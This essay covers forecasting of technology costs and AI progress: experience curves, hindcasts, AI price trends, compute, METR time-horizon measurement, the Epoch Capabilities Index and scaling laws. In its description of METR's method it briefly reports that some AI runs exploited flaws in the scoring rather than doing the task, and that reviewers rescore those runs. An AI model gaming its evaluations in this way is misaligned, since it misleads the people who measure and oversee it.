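Suppose a product costs $100 today and its cost has been falling at a rate of μ = 0.1. The forecast for ten years from now is $37. Take σ = 0.1, which is about normal for a technology improving at this speed. With 20 past changes, the variance is 0.01 × (10 + 5) = 0.15, a standard deviation of 0.39. With only five, it is 0.01 × (10 + 20) = 0.30, a standard deviation of 0.55. In dollars, the 95% interval widens from $17–$79 to $13–$108, so with only five past changes we can't rule out that the product will be no cheaper in ten years.

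Even these intervals are too narrow, partly because the forecaster has to estimate σ from the same few observations. Farmer and Lafond therefore replace the normal distribution with Student's t, which assigns more probability to large errors. With m = 5, the expected ratio of squared error to estimated variance is twice what it would be if σ were known.

The other reason is *autocorrelation*. Yearly changes in cost are not fully independent, and an unusually good year tends to come before another good one. Some of this is an artifact of using annual averages. Farmer and Lafond let each year's change include a fraction θ of the previous year's shock. For long series and long horizons, this multiplies the variance by about (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²), or 1.9 with their preferred value of θ = 0.63. The effect on the example is somewhat smaller but still large:

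| Past yearly changes used | 95% interval, independent shocks | 95% interval, θ = 0.63 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | $17–$79 | $13–$102 |
| 5 | $13–$108 | $9–$149 |

*The product costs $100 now, the central forecast for ten years ahead is $37, and σ is known to be 0.1.*

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies. They based each forecast on only five yearly changes, so they could make 6,391 forecasts, looking up to 20 years ahead. Because many of these forecasts overlapped, they also simulated thousands of data sets to see how far the results could differ from the formula by chance. Errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicts, and shrank when the researchers used more past data. But the version of the formula that assumes independent shocks predicted squared errors only about half as large as the real ones.

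A θ of 0.63 closed the gap, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because Farmer and Lafond chose that value to match the errors. When they estimated θ separately for each technology and averaged the results, they got only about 0.25, which their tests rejected as too low. So θ = 0.63 probably makes up for other faults in the model as well as autocorrelation. It is still impressive that one number could fit the errors at 20 different horizons. Farmer and Lafond say they can't tell whether the model is correctly specified.

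At horizons beyond 11 years, costs also tended to fall a little more slowly than forecast, though few of the data series were long enough to test this well.

Technologies that improved faster were less predictable. The standard deviation of yearly changes, σ, was roughly 0.02 plus three quarters of the rate of improvement, μ, so a technology with a μ of 0.5 would typically have a σ of about 0.4, four times the value in the example. Computer memory has similar values. Its price fell by more than a third each year, but even with 20 years of data, a ten-year forecast could easily be wrong by a factor of four in either direction.

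### Putting production back in

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, did the same for Wright's law. They related the yearly change in log cost to the yearly change in log cumulative production and tested the resulting model on 51 of the 53 technologies. They left out DNA sequencing, which had no production data, and electric ranges, whose production hadn't grown.

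In their version the variance of the error is

σ²(τ + F²/P)

where F is the total growth in log cumulative production over the forecast period, and P is the sum of the squared yearly growth rates in the past data. If growth is always g, then F = gτ and P = mg², and the formula turns back into σ²(τ + τ²/m). Sahal's result therefore covers the size of the errors as well as the forecasts.

If production has grown unevenly, P is larger and the forecaster can estimate b more precisely, so Wright's law should beat the time trend. The advantage is rarely large, because cumulative production adds up many years of output, which smooths out yearly fluctuations. If annual output grows by 10% on average with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the growth of cumulative production would have a standard deviation of only about 2 points, according to an approximation that Lafond and colleagues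 derived.

As expected, the two methods made very similar errors, usually in the same direction, and Wright's law did only slightly better. For solar modules, b was 0.380 and cumulative production grew at a rate of 0.318. Their product, 0.121, equals the directly measured rate of decline. This hindcast also assumed that future production was known.

Alberth reported in 2008 that experience curves were vastly better than time trends, whereas three newer studies found a near tie. But Alberth measured horizons in doublings of production instead of years, and the newer studies used far more systematic hindcasts. The newer studies aren't independent of each other, though, because they draw mostly on the same database and J. Doyne Farmer is an author of all three.

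### Does making more cause costs to fall?

A forecast can be accurate without correctly explaining why costs fall, as long as production keeps growing as before. But predicting what would happen if a government doubled its orders, or if demand collapsed, requires knowing the cause.

Cumulative production and cost could be correlated for other reasons. Lower prices attract more buyers, so falling costs may be driving production up. Costs may also fall because of research or better materials from another industry. A learning rate can therefore be very misleading. The rate for milk works out at 83% in the data that Lafond and colleagues used, which measure milk's performance instead of its cost, but farmers surely don't learn that much from repetition. The rate is so high because productivity improved by about 2% a year while cumulative production grew so slowly that it would take a century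 to double, so one doubling includes a century of progress.

Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, used American military production in World War II to separate cause from correlation. The army bought tanks and aircraft because it needed them, not because they had become cheaper. Production also rose steeply and then dropped, so experience didn't simply grow in step with time. Ford began making its M-20 armored car in May 1943, and output peaked at 400 a month that September before dropping sharply by the following spring. The labor needed for each car kept falling more or less throughout.

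The researchers used 152 monthly records of labor productivity, unit costs for more than 500 products, and price indices for military contracts. They concluded that experience and a general time trend each accounted for about half of the average fall in cost. If the same were true of the earlier example with a 20% learning rate, doubling production would by itself cut costs by only about 11%, and the rest of the apparent effect would be progress that would have happened without the extra production.

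This is good evidence that production matters, but the even split is an average, and the effect of experience varied greatly between products. Studies of single factories have also reached different conclusions. Mishina found that productivity at Boeing's B-17 bomber plant stopped growing when production slowed, and Thompson attributed most of the gains in building Liberty cargo ships to extra equipment. The wartime data also cannot show whether experience works through practice on the factory floor or through things that tend to accompany it, such as research. Applying the 50–50 split to a modern industry without further evidence would be risky.

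### Products missing from the data

A database of technologies that people thought worth studying will contain too many successes. Lafond and colleagues warn of this strong sample bias in their own data, which come from published experience curves. A large share of the records comes from a single collection on chemicals that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972.

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and removed 13 that had not clearly improved, including crude oil, corn and nuclear electricity. They said explicitly that they were studying only technologies that improve. But they used each technology's complete record to decide whether it had improved, and a forecaster halfway through that period would not have had the complete record. The cost of nuclear electricity rose by about 14% a year in their data. Someone who expected it to fall, as experts did for decades, would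 have made a large error that the hindcast leaves out.

The results stayed much the same when they removed half of the remaining technologies at random, so no small group of products was responsible for the findings. But this check can't correct for failures that were never in the sample. Costs have risen with experience for nuclear power and, according to a speaker at a National Academies workshop, for the Lockheed TriStar airliner. Many other products have no cost trend at all. Coal, for example, costs about the same as it did in 1890, after adjusting for inflation.

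The hindcasts are therefore best read as estimates of how wrong a forecast will be if it assumes that a technology's steady improvement will continue. They are much less informative about whether a new technology will start to improve.

### When a trend bends

An obvious objection to extrapolating a trend is that trends end. Farmer and Lafond reply that some trends in their data did change, and that their results already include the resulting errors. These breaks were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. This is a fair reply when the forecaster knows nothing special about the technology. It is less reassuring when there is a particular reason to expect a break, because the forecast interval is based on how often trends have broken across all the technologies in the data, not on the circumstances of the one being forecast.

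The method mainly assumes that all technologies follow the same kind of random process and differ only in μ and σ. Without this assumption, a few years of data on one product would give little indication of how wrong its forecast might be. The method also assumes that μ and σ stay constant and that the unit being measured stays the same. A kilowatt-hour is a fairly stable unit, but a television set changed a great deal between 1950 and 1970. Computing may not have a constant μ. Nagy and colleagues cite evidence that information technology has improved faster than exponentially over long periods. If so, a time trend would eventually be too pessimistic.

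A trend can also change even if the underlying technologies keep improving at the same rates. For example, a product might cost $100, of which $50 is for a component that gets 10% cheaper every year and $50 is for installation that never gets cheaper. The total falls by 5% in the first year. After 20 years, the component costs about $6, and the total falls by only about 1% a year.

Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, found that wind turbines have become about 4% cheaper each year, but the other costs of building a wind farm haven't declined, perhaps because larger turbines are harder to install. They expect the cost of wind electricity to approach a floor of about $35 per megawatt-hour. For solar power, panel costs and other construction costs have both fallen by about 12% a year, so a floor isn't visible yet. Extrapolating only total costs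 would miss this difference between wind and solar.

Baumgärtner and Farmer also report that actual renewable costs have typically stayed within the 95% intervals of earlier forecasts made with these methods. That is encouraging, although solar power was already one of the great successes when researchers chose to forecast it. Farmer and Lafond recommended using their method alongside expert opinion, and others have since compared the two for forecasting energy costs.

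Solar power may soon provide a clearer test of Wright's law against the time trend, because its production can't keep growing at the current rate. If it did, solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036. The time trend gives a solar cost of about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050, while Wright's law gives $12 to $15 under plausible assumptions about slower growth. Even after 24 years, the gap between the two forecasts is small compared with the uncertainty in either one.

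## Cost and capability trends in AI

AI has no unit of output as stable as the kilowatt-hour. Companies sell access to language models by the *token*, a word or part of a word, but a token from one model can be far more useful than a token from another. Newer models also tend to generate many more tokens because they reason at length before answering, so the price of completing a task can rise even as the price per token falls.

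### The price of a fixed level of performance

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, held performance constant instead and tracked the cost of running a whole benchmark. They chose GPQA-Diamond, which consists of difficult science questions, a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition, and SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real faults in software. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, had recorded each model's score and the number of tokens it used. For prices, the researchers went to old copies of a price list by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, which the Internet Archive had saved between April 2024 and November 2025. They took the lowest price that any provider charged for each model and multiplied it by the number of tokens. They then fitted

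log(benchmark price) = β₀ + β₁·log(s/(1 − s)) + β₂·t

where s is the model's score and t is the date in years. This is a time trend with one extra term for the score. Among models with equal scores, the price falls by a factor of e^(−β₂) each year, so if β₂ is −1.67, the same performance costs 5.3 times less a year later.

The main results cover only the best-value models, meaning those that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score:

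| Benchmark | Yearly price fall, best-value models | 90% interval | Yearly price fall, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 5.3× | 2.4–11.5× | 3.8× |
| Mock AIME | 11.7× | 5.3–25.9× | 7.0× |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7× | 0.7–32.2× | 1.6× |

*A factor below 1 would mean that prices rose.*

Gundlach and colleagues put the fall in costs at five- to tenfold each year. The real uncertainty is much wider than that range, particularly for software, where the main estimate uses only 13 observations and is compatible with no fall.

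Ben Cottier and others at Epoch AI had earlier found that the price per token for a given performance was falling by a factor of 10 to 1,000 a year. Gundlach and colleagues think their estimates are lower for three reasons: they count the extra tokens that reasoning models use, they leave out the market's first years, and they have nearly ten times as many models per benchmark. The first seems the most important for forecasting, since customers pay for those extra tokens too.

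Prices have fallen at different rates across the market. The price fell 31-fold a year among models with the highest GPQA-Diamond scores, but only 1.7-fold a year among those with the lowest. A newly achieved level of performance may well get cheaper very quickly at first, but extending that initial rate over many years would be risky.

The hindcasts of other technologies give a rough idea of how wrong a price forecast could be. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also vary more from year to year. For a price falling 5.3-fold a year, their rule of thumb gives a σ (the standard deviation of yearly changes in log price) of about 1.3. With only 19 months of data, the standard deviation of a one-year forecast would be a factor of five, so the price could easily stay where it is or fall 27-fold. The rule probably doesn't hold well for prices that fall this fast, so these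 numbers are only rough, but 19 months is a very short record for any forecast that reaches into the 2030s.

### Record performance at rising cost

The cost of running the best-performing models rose even as the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance fell. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running a benchmark's record-holding model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. Their estimate is imprecise, partly because each benchmark had only five to seven record-holders. Record-holders tend to be larger and to generate more reasoning text, both of which require more computation. If the price of computation falls tenfold but the next small improvement takes a hundred times as much computation, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one.

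Higher spending also accounts for some of the progress in scores. On GPQA-Diamond, the odds of a correct answer rose 3.7-fold a year among the best-value models, but only about twofold once the researchers controlled for running cost. From a starting score of 50%, these rates would give scores of 79% and 66% a year later. Controlling for cost made less difference on the other two benchmarks, possibly because developers improved mathematics and programming more directly through *reinforcement learning*, in which a model practices tasks and training reinforces successful attempts.

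Anyone who extrapolates the trend in record scores also assumes that somebody will keep paying more to run the best model. Solar forecasts don't need a similar assumption, because buyers benefit from falling panel prices without having to buy a more expensive panel every year.

### Compute, chips and better algorithms

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, last updated in November 2026, estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in total. Training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year. Since 2023, the inflation-adjusted performance per dollar of AI chips has grown 1.49-fold a year. The periods don't match exactly, but multiplying the two rates gives 5.2, close to the fivefold growth in compute. On a logarithmic scale, about three quarters of the growth in training compute came from higher spending and a quarter from better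 performance per dollar.

The trend in training compute mostly reflects how much a few companies have been willing to spend. It has been very steady, but a fall in investors' confidence could end it within a year or two. Such a fall could hardly end the trend in chip performance that quickly.

Growth in chip sales has slowed. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy Nvidia's H100 chip after ChatGPT came out. Since 2024 it has grown about 2.5-fold a year. If the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year while sales grow 2.5-fold, the share of new chips needed for the largest run will double every year, growing eightfold in three years. The two rates can't stay this far apart indefinitely, but developers can delay the problem by training for longer, and Epoch AI writes that the trends appear set to continue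 through 2030.

A one-gigawatt data center takes about two years to build, so forecasters can estimate computing capacity over roughly that period from what is under construction, which is better than extending a trend line. The largest known site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has a capacity equal to about 1.5 million H100s. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028.

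Developers also need less compute over time to reach a given level of performance, a trend called *algorithmic progress*. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to train a language model to a fixed standard was halving about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain each year. If that rate still held, *effective compute* (physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms) would be growing about 14-fold a year.

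That estimate predates the reasoning models that companies have sold since late 2024. Gundlach and colleagues provide a newer estimate, but for the cost of running models instead of training them. They looked only at *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, because competition should keep their prices close to the cost of the computation. For the best-value open models, the price of a fixed level of performance fell 4.6-fold a year on GPQA-Diamond and 4.7-fold on the mock AIME. They divided these rates by the improvement in hardware and attributed the remaining factor of about three to algorithms.

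This number is sensitive to which models they include. With all open models instead of the best-value ones, the same calculation gives 1.9 for the mock AIME and 0.85 for GPQA-Diamond. The GPQA-Diamond figure would mean that algorithms got slightly worse. The choice of hardware trend matters much less. They divided by 1.43, which treats a 30% yearly gain in performance per dollar as a 30% fall in cost. Dividing by Epoch AI's current figure of 1.49 would give 3.1 on both benchmarks.

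The old figure of 2.8 measures efficiency in training models, while the new figure of 3 measures efficiency in running them. A developer can train a small model on far more data than usual, which makes it more expensive to train and cheaper to run. Efficiency in running models can therefore improve while efficiency in training stays the same or gets worse, so the similarity of the two figures doesn't confirm that algorithmic progress has been steady, and the newer one can't establish whether the eight-month halving continued.

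### Cumulative production of what?

An experience curve for AI would need a measure of cumulative production, and there are at least three candidates.

Chips are the most natural choice for an experience curve, because manufacturers learn by making them and Epoch AI has data on sales. Suppose the total computing power ever sold has grown 2.5-fold a year, like quarterly sales, while performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold. Then the exponent is b = ln 1.49 ÷ ln 2.5 = 0.44, a learning rate of 26%. This looks like an ordinary experience curve, but it fits badly in the one period that could test it. Sales were then growing sixfold a year, so an exponent of 0.44 implies that performance per dollar should have more than doubled annually. Epoch AI finds that it stayed nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, grew to a majority of new spending.

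This doesn't refute Wright's law for chips. New designs take years, so the benefits of experience may arrive late and all at once. The data are also the prices buyers paid, which Nvidia had little reason to cut while customers were competing for every chip it could make. But two chip generations are far too few to estimate a learning rate, and the 26% is only calculated from two trends.

Tokens served would be a better measure of experience in running models, since companies presumably learn to serve tokens more cheaply as they serve more of them. But the amount of work per token has changed, and a forecaster would need consistent counts from all the large providers. A curve relating performance to cumulative training compute would mix the effect of experience with the effect of scale, because more compute improves a model directly, even if its developer has learned nothing.

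The most widely used AI curves plot trends against time, including the price estimates from Gundlach and colleagues, Epoch AI's compute trends and the charts of AI capability. Using time instead of cumulative production makes little difference to a forecast while production grows exponentially at a constant rate, as Sahal's result implies. The choice could start to matter now that growth in chip sales has slowed.

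### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's chart of time horizons shows the best-known capability trend. Version 1.1, published in early 2026, uses 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A program scores each attempt.

METR first finds out how long each task takes a person. It typically pays about four professionals to attempt a task as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours average to two hours. Fithian notes that METR had no valid times for 29% of the tasks, for instance because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's estimate instead. METR thinks its figures probably overstate how long the work would take someone who already knew the project, and compares its participants to new hires or freelancers.

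Each AI model attempts every task six times. Reviewers look for and rescore runs in which the model exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work. Evaluating one model usually takes at least a week or two.

METR next fits a logistic curve to the model's successes and failures:

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β·log₂ t

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes people t minutes, α reflects the model's overall ability, and β sets how quickly its chances fall as tasks get longer. METR gives less weight to each task in a large group of similar tasks. The 50% time horizon is the t at which the right-hand side is zero, or 2^(α/β). For 80%, the log odds are ln 4 ≈ 1.39, and the horizon is 2^((α − 1.39)/β).

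For example, a model with α = 4.94 and β = 0.6 has a 50% horizon of 2^8.23 minutes, or five hours. Its 80% horizon is only about one hour, and it has a 27% chance of completing a 16-hour task. The last step is to plot the horizons against the models' release dates and fit a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The method does not use release dates to estimate the horizons, so it does not build in exponential growth.

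The 50% in a 50% horizon is an average over tasks of that length, and a model's chance of success on a single task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon is therefore less informative than its name suggests about whether AI can do a particular two-hour job.

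Other curves give similar results, at least in mathematics. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to a collection of programming puzzles, and also tried a formula in which a model's chance of success falls exponentially with the time a human needs. Both approaches ranked the models in nearly the same order and gave similar horizons. The paper warns that a horizon depends on the type of task and on the people who supply the human times, so it summarizes performance on one benchmark and is not a fixed property of the model.

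### Why the doubling time keeps changing

METR's 2025 paper reported that time horizons were doubling about every seven months. Version 1.1 added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. METR then compared the trends under both sets of tasks:

| Trend starts in | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

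*METR did not retest the models from before 2023, so the version 1.1 trend from 2019 uses their old results.*

The estimated doubling time depends more on the start date than on the tasks. The horizon grows 3.6-fold a year if it doubles every 196 days, sevenfold if every 131 days, and 17-fold if every 89 days. METR's original paper had already noted a possible speed-up in 2024, but *METR time horizons now 10x year* points out that this observation rested on only six data points.

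The new tasks also cut the post-2023 doubling time by about a fifth, because METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, although the models had not changed. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and it had no strict rule for choosing them. In March 2026 it also corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had affected its measurements, so the version 1.1 figures are somewhat out of date.

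In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues updated the chart with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports a doubling time of 3.6 months and a horizon of about one working week for recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

The seven-month doubling time is measured from 2019 and the four-month one from 2023, so the often-quoted sequence of seven, four and then 3.6 months doesn't show that progress sped up with each update. Version 1.1 already gave a doubling time of 89 days, or 2.9 months, for the period since 2024. If the 3.6-month figure covers roughly the same period, the latest estimate implies slightly slower progress than the previous one. There is good evidence for a faster trend since 2024, but evidence for a further acceleration in 2026 has to come from elsewhere, since neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own index of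 capability has a break in its trend this year, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

### Wide intervals and estimated times

The horizons of the best models are also the least certain. Fitting a logistic curve requires both successes and failures, and METR had too few tasks hard enough for the newest models to fail. With the original tasks, METR estimated a horizon of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% interval from 110 to 1,268 minutes. Doubling the number of long tasks raised the estimate to 320 minutes and narrowed the interval to between 170 and 729. The interval was wide again for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out soon afterwards. Its estimated horizon was 12 hours, and Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence that the interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

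The longer tasks in the November update should help with this, but measuring a week-long task properly means paying several people for a week each, and some of them will fail. Faisal reports that most of the human times in the new set are estimates, as they were for the longest tasks in version 1.1. The part of the scale that matters most for forecasts therefore depends heavily on experts' guesses about how long the tasks would take people.

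ErnestScribbler found another reason to doubt the exact numbers. METR averages only the successful human attempts, and people who gave up on a task would presumably have needed longer than those who finished. Accounting for the failures raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. This correction would hardly affect the doubling time if it applied equally to easy and hard tasks. But if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, those tasks would look too short, and the chart would understate recent growth. ErnestScribbler could not test this with the public data and has asked METR for more.

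### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian replaced this straight line with a flexible curve fitted to the data. The curve was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes, where longer tasks are barely harder for AI than shorter ones. In that interval, a small improvement in a model can therefore multiply its time horizon by ten or more.

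The flexible curve predicted held-out results better on all 12 of the study's measures. Most of the gain came from models of the GPT-4 period, with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of these models' new horizon estimates fell outside METR's 95% intervals. The old and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest models, so the flat stretch is not a reason to distrust the latest horizons. However, a trend line that starts in 2023 begins in the least reliable part of the scale, since METR puts GPT-4's horizon at about 3.5 minutes.

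*BRIDGE* (2026) seems to contradict this. It fitted a straight line relating the difficulty of METR's tasks for AI to the logarithm of the time humans take on them, and the line explained 81% of the variation. But the tasks take humans from a few seconds to more than a day, and a line can fit well across such a wide range and still be wrong in part of it. *BRIDGE* did not test whether the relationship bends.

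Fithian also used the same statistical model to score each AI's ability without using human completion times, and after rescaling, those scores match METR's published horizons almost perfectly. METR's chart thus seems to be a good record of how models compare on these tasks, even where the minutes on its axis are misleading. However, the relationship between human time and difficulty could become flat or steep again for tasks that take weeks, and a forecaster who extends the line to month-long tasks has to assume that it won't.

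### Many benchmarks on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does not use data on how long tasks take humans, so it can combine many benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* explains that this is useful because no single benchmark can show a long trend. A benchmark can't distinguish between models that have saturated it or between weak models that all score 0%, and models now pass through the range in between too quickly.

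The solution resembles the way exam boards compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI estimates an ability C for each model, together with a difficulty D and a slope k for each benchmark, so that the scores fit

expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−k(C − D)))

as closely as possible. Suppose model A scores 50% on an easy benchmark and model C scores 88% on a hard one, but no benchmark has results for both. Model B has taken both tests and scored 88% on the easy one and 50% on the hard one. If both slopes are 1, B is two units above A, and C is two units above B. That puts C four units above A. With enough overlapping results, the same reasoning links models that are years apart.

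The size of a unit is arbitrary, so a score of 160 has no meaning by itself, but growth rates can be compared. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* checked four measures of capability and found a clear acceleration in several of them at about the same time. These measures mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. According to the analysis, progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

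The ECI rises linearly while the time horizon grows exponentially mostly because they use different units. In METR's formula, ability is proportional to the logarithm of the horizon, so steady gains in ability make the horizon double at regular intervals. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months and the ECI gains 14 points a year, one doubling corresponds to about 4 points. Neither chart can show whether AI is "really" improving linearly or exponentially, because benchmarks are fairly good at establishing which of two models is better but much worse at measuring by how much.

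A single score can also hide differences between skills. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had the highest ECI, 166, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was second with 164. But Lee shows in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Fable 5.1 led 167 to 164 on software benchmarks alone. At 14 points a year, three points is between two and three months of progress. A forecaster interested in automated programming would therefore get a slightly different answer from the general index than from the software one.

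### Work that needs judgment

Published experience curves leave out many technologies that never improved, and capability charts similarly tend to leave out tasks without a checkable answer. These tasks are much harder to turn into benchmarks, and also harder for developers to train their models on.

In its November update, METR also asked models to design new evaluations that its own researchers could use, and to score philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring the arguments. Choosing what to measure is a large part of research, so these results are directly relevant to forecasts of when AI will automate it.

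Tests on ordinary office work support the same conclusion. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks that Epoch AI needed done, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees. Two of the six had the highest ECI scores of any model. The ECI may still rank models correctly, but these results show that a model with a record score can produce work that an employer would not accept.

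Naam argues that the gap between benchmarks and real work is growing, so forecasters cannot correct for it by subtracting a constant. At 80% reliability, OpenAI's internal time horizon grew much more slowly than METR's trend between June and October 2026. If this continues, METR's trend will give the wrong doubling time for real work as well as the wrong level, and the error in doubling time would be a more serious problem for forecasts than the 33-fold difference in level. However, this evidence is limited to four months of data from one company, and employees probably give AI harder work as they learn what it can do.

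AI is also improving at tasks that need judgment. By METR's rating, every model's evaluation designs were "clearly below the bar" a year before the update, while those of Claude Opus 5.5 are now "borderline above the bar". Nobody can fit a doubling time to two verbal ratings, and Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects that trends on hard-to-verify tasks will remain difficult to establish.

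## Scaling laws and their link to experience curves

A scaling law, unlike a trend line for time horizons or benchmark scores, accounts for what developers put into their models, such as compute. A forecaster can therefore use it to estimate what would happen if a company trained a far larger model than any that exists, or if compute became harder to get.

### From small models to a large one

Developers use scaling laws mainly to plan expensive training runs. They train a series of small models, measure the pretraining loss of each, fit a formula to the results, and use it to predict the loss of a much larger model. The loss is the average of −ln p over all the tokens in a test text, where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in seven would have a loss of ln 7, or about 1.95.

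The best-known formula comes from a 2022 paper by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, the internal values that training adjusts, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the loss that would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because text is never fully predictable. The other two terms make up the *reducible loss*. One shrinks as the model gets bigger and the other as it trains on more data.

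Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with up to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. To find the five constants, a program starts from a guess and adjusts it until the predicted losses stop getting closer to the measured ones. It repeats this from 4,500 starting points and keeps the best result. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, later refitted the formula to part of the same data and got

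loss = 1.817 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366

Chinchilla, the model Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their law, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.4 trillion tokens. For these values, the refitted formula gives a loss of 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075, or about 1.97.

Training takes roughly six floating-point operations per parameter per token, so compute is C ≈ 6ND, and with a fixed budget a larger model has to make do with less data. Minimizing the loss for a given C, as Novikov does in *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2026), gives

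best N ∝ C^(β/(α + β))

lowest reducible loss ∝ C^(−γ), where γ = αβ/(α + β)

With the refitted constants, γ is 0.178. Halving the reducible loss therefore takes about 49 times as much compute.

### Why the 2020 and 2022 laws disagreed

Under the 2020 law from Jared Kaplan and colleagues, the best model size N grew with compute C as C^0.88, while under the 2022 law it grew as C^0.5. A developer with ten times the compute would make the model 7.6 times larger and use 1.3 times as much data under the first law, but would increase both about 3.2-fold under the second. GPT-3 and several later models followed the 2020 law. Extended to Chinchilla's compute budget, that law would have given a model of 3.8 trillion parameters trained on only 26 billion tokens. Kaplan and colleagues also published an adjusted exponent of 0.73, which gives a less extreme answer. Chinchilla outperformed larger models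 trained with similar compute, which settled which law developers should follow but didn't explain why the two laws disagreed.

In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) found the explanation by reproducing the 2020 result and then changing one thing at a time. They did more than 900 training runs, using models with 5 million to 901 million parameters.

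| Method | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| Reproduction of the 2020 method | 0.84 |
| Also counting the compute used by the final layer | 0.71 |
| Also shortening the warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
| Also tuning the training settings for each model size | 0.50 |

*Results for one of two data sets. The other gave 0.86, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.52.*

All three problems mainly affected the smallest models. Leaving out the final layer makes little difference to the estimated compute of a large model, but it misses most of the compute of a very small one. The warm-up, an opening phase in which the model learns in smaller steps, was so long in the 2020 study that small models needed extra data to get through it. These errors changed the slope of the fitted line, which produced a huge error for large models when the line was extended over several orders of magnitude.

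Hoffmann and colleagues had instead suspected the schedule by which the steps shrink again later in training. Porian and colleagues tested this and found that the schedule made little difference. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) also traced the discrepancy to the way the 2020 study counted parameters and to its small models, so the two explanations partly agree.

### Errors in the 2022 fit

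The 2022 law was also flawed. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best balance of model size and data in three ways. Two supported the ratio they used for Chinchilla, about 20 tokens per parameter, but the constants in their published formula implied about 70.

Besiroglu and colleagues didn't have the original data, so they reconstructed 240 of the training runs from the positions and colors of the dots in a published chart. They found that the 2022 paper's constants fitted the data badly, partly because they had been rounded too much. The fitting program had also stopped too early because it averaged the errors across runs instead of summing them, which one of the paper's lead authors confirmed. The published confidence interval for one exponent ran from 0.454 to 0.455, and an interval that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs. The refitted formula implies a ratio of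 about 20, in line with the other two methods.

The Chinchilla ratio of about 20 training tokens per parameter has held up fairly well. The 2022 paper was ambiguous about the sizes of its models, with possible readings up to 15% apart, but Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that every reading still gave about 20. The ratio does depend on the form of the scaling law. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) fixed the exponents in advance, including a compute exponent of 1/6, then fitted the constants to the Chinchilla models and got a ratio of 36.

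Very different constants can fit the same data about equally well, which is a more serious problem for forecasting. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the 2022 formula in the standard way to four published sets of training runs, including one for Meta's Llama 3. They then searched for other constants that matched the data at least as well, and compared the predictions at 300 times the largest training compute in each set. Depending on the data set, the most pessimistic fit predicted that reaching the same loss would take 14 to 146 times as much compute as the most optimistic fit predicted.

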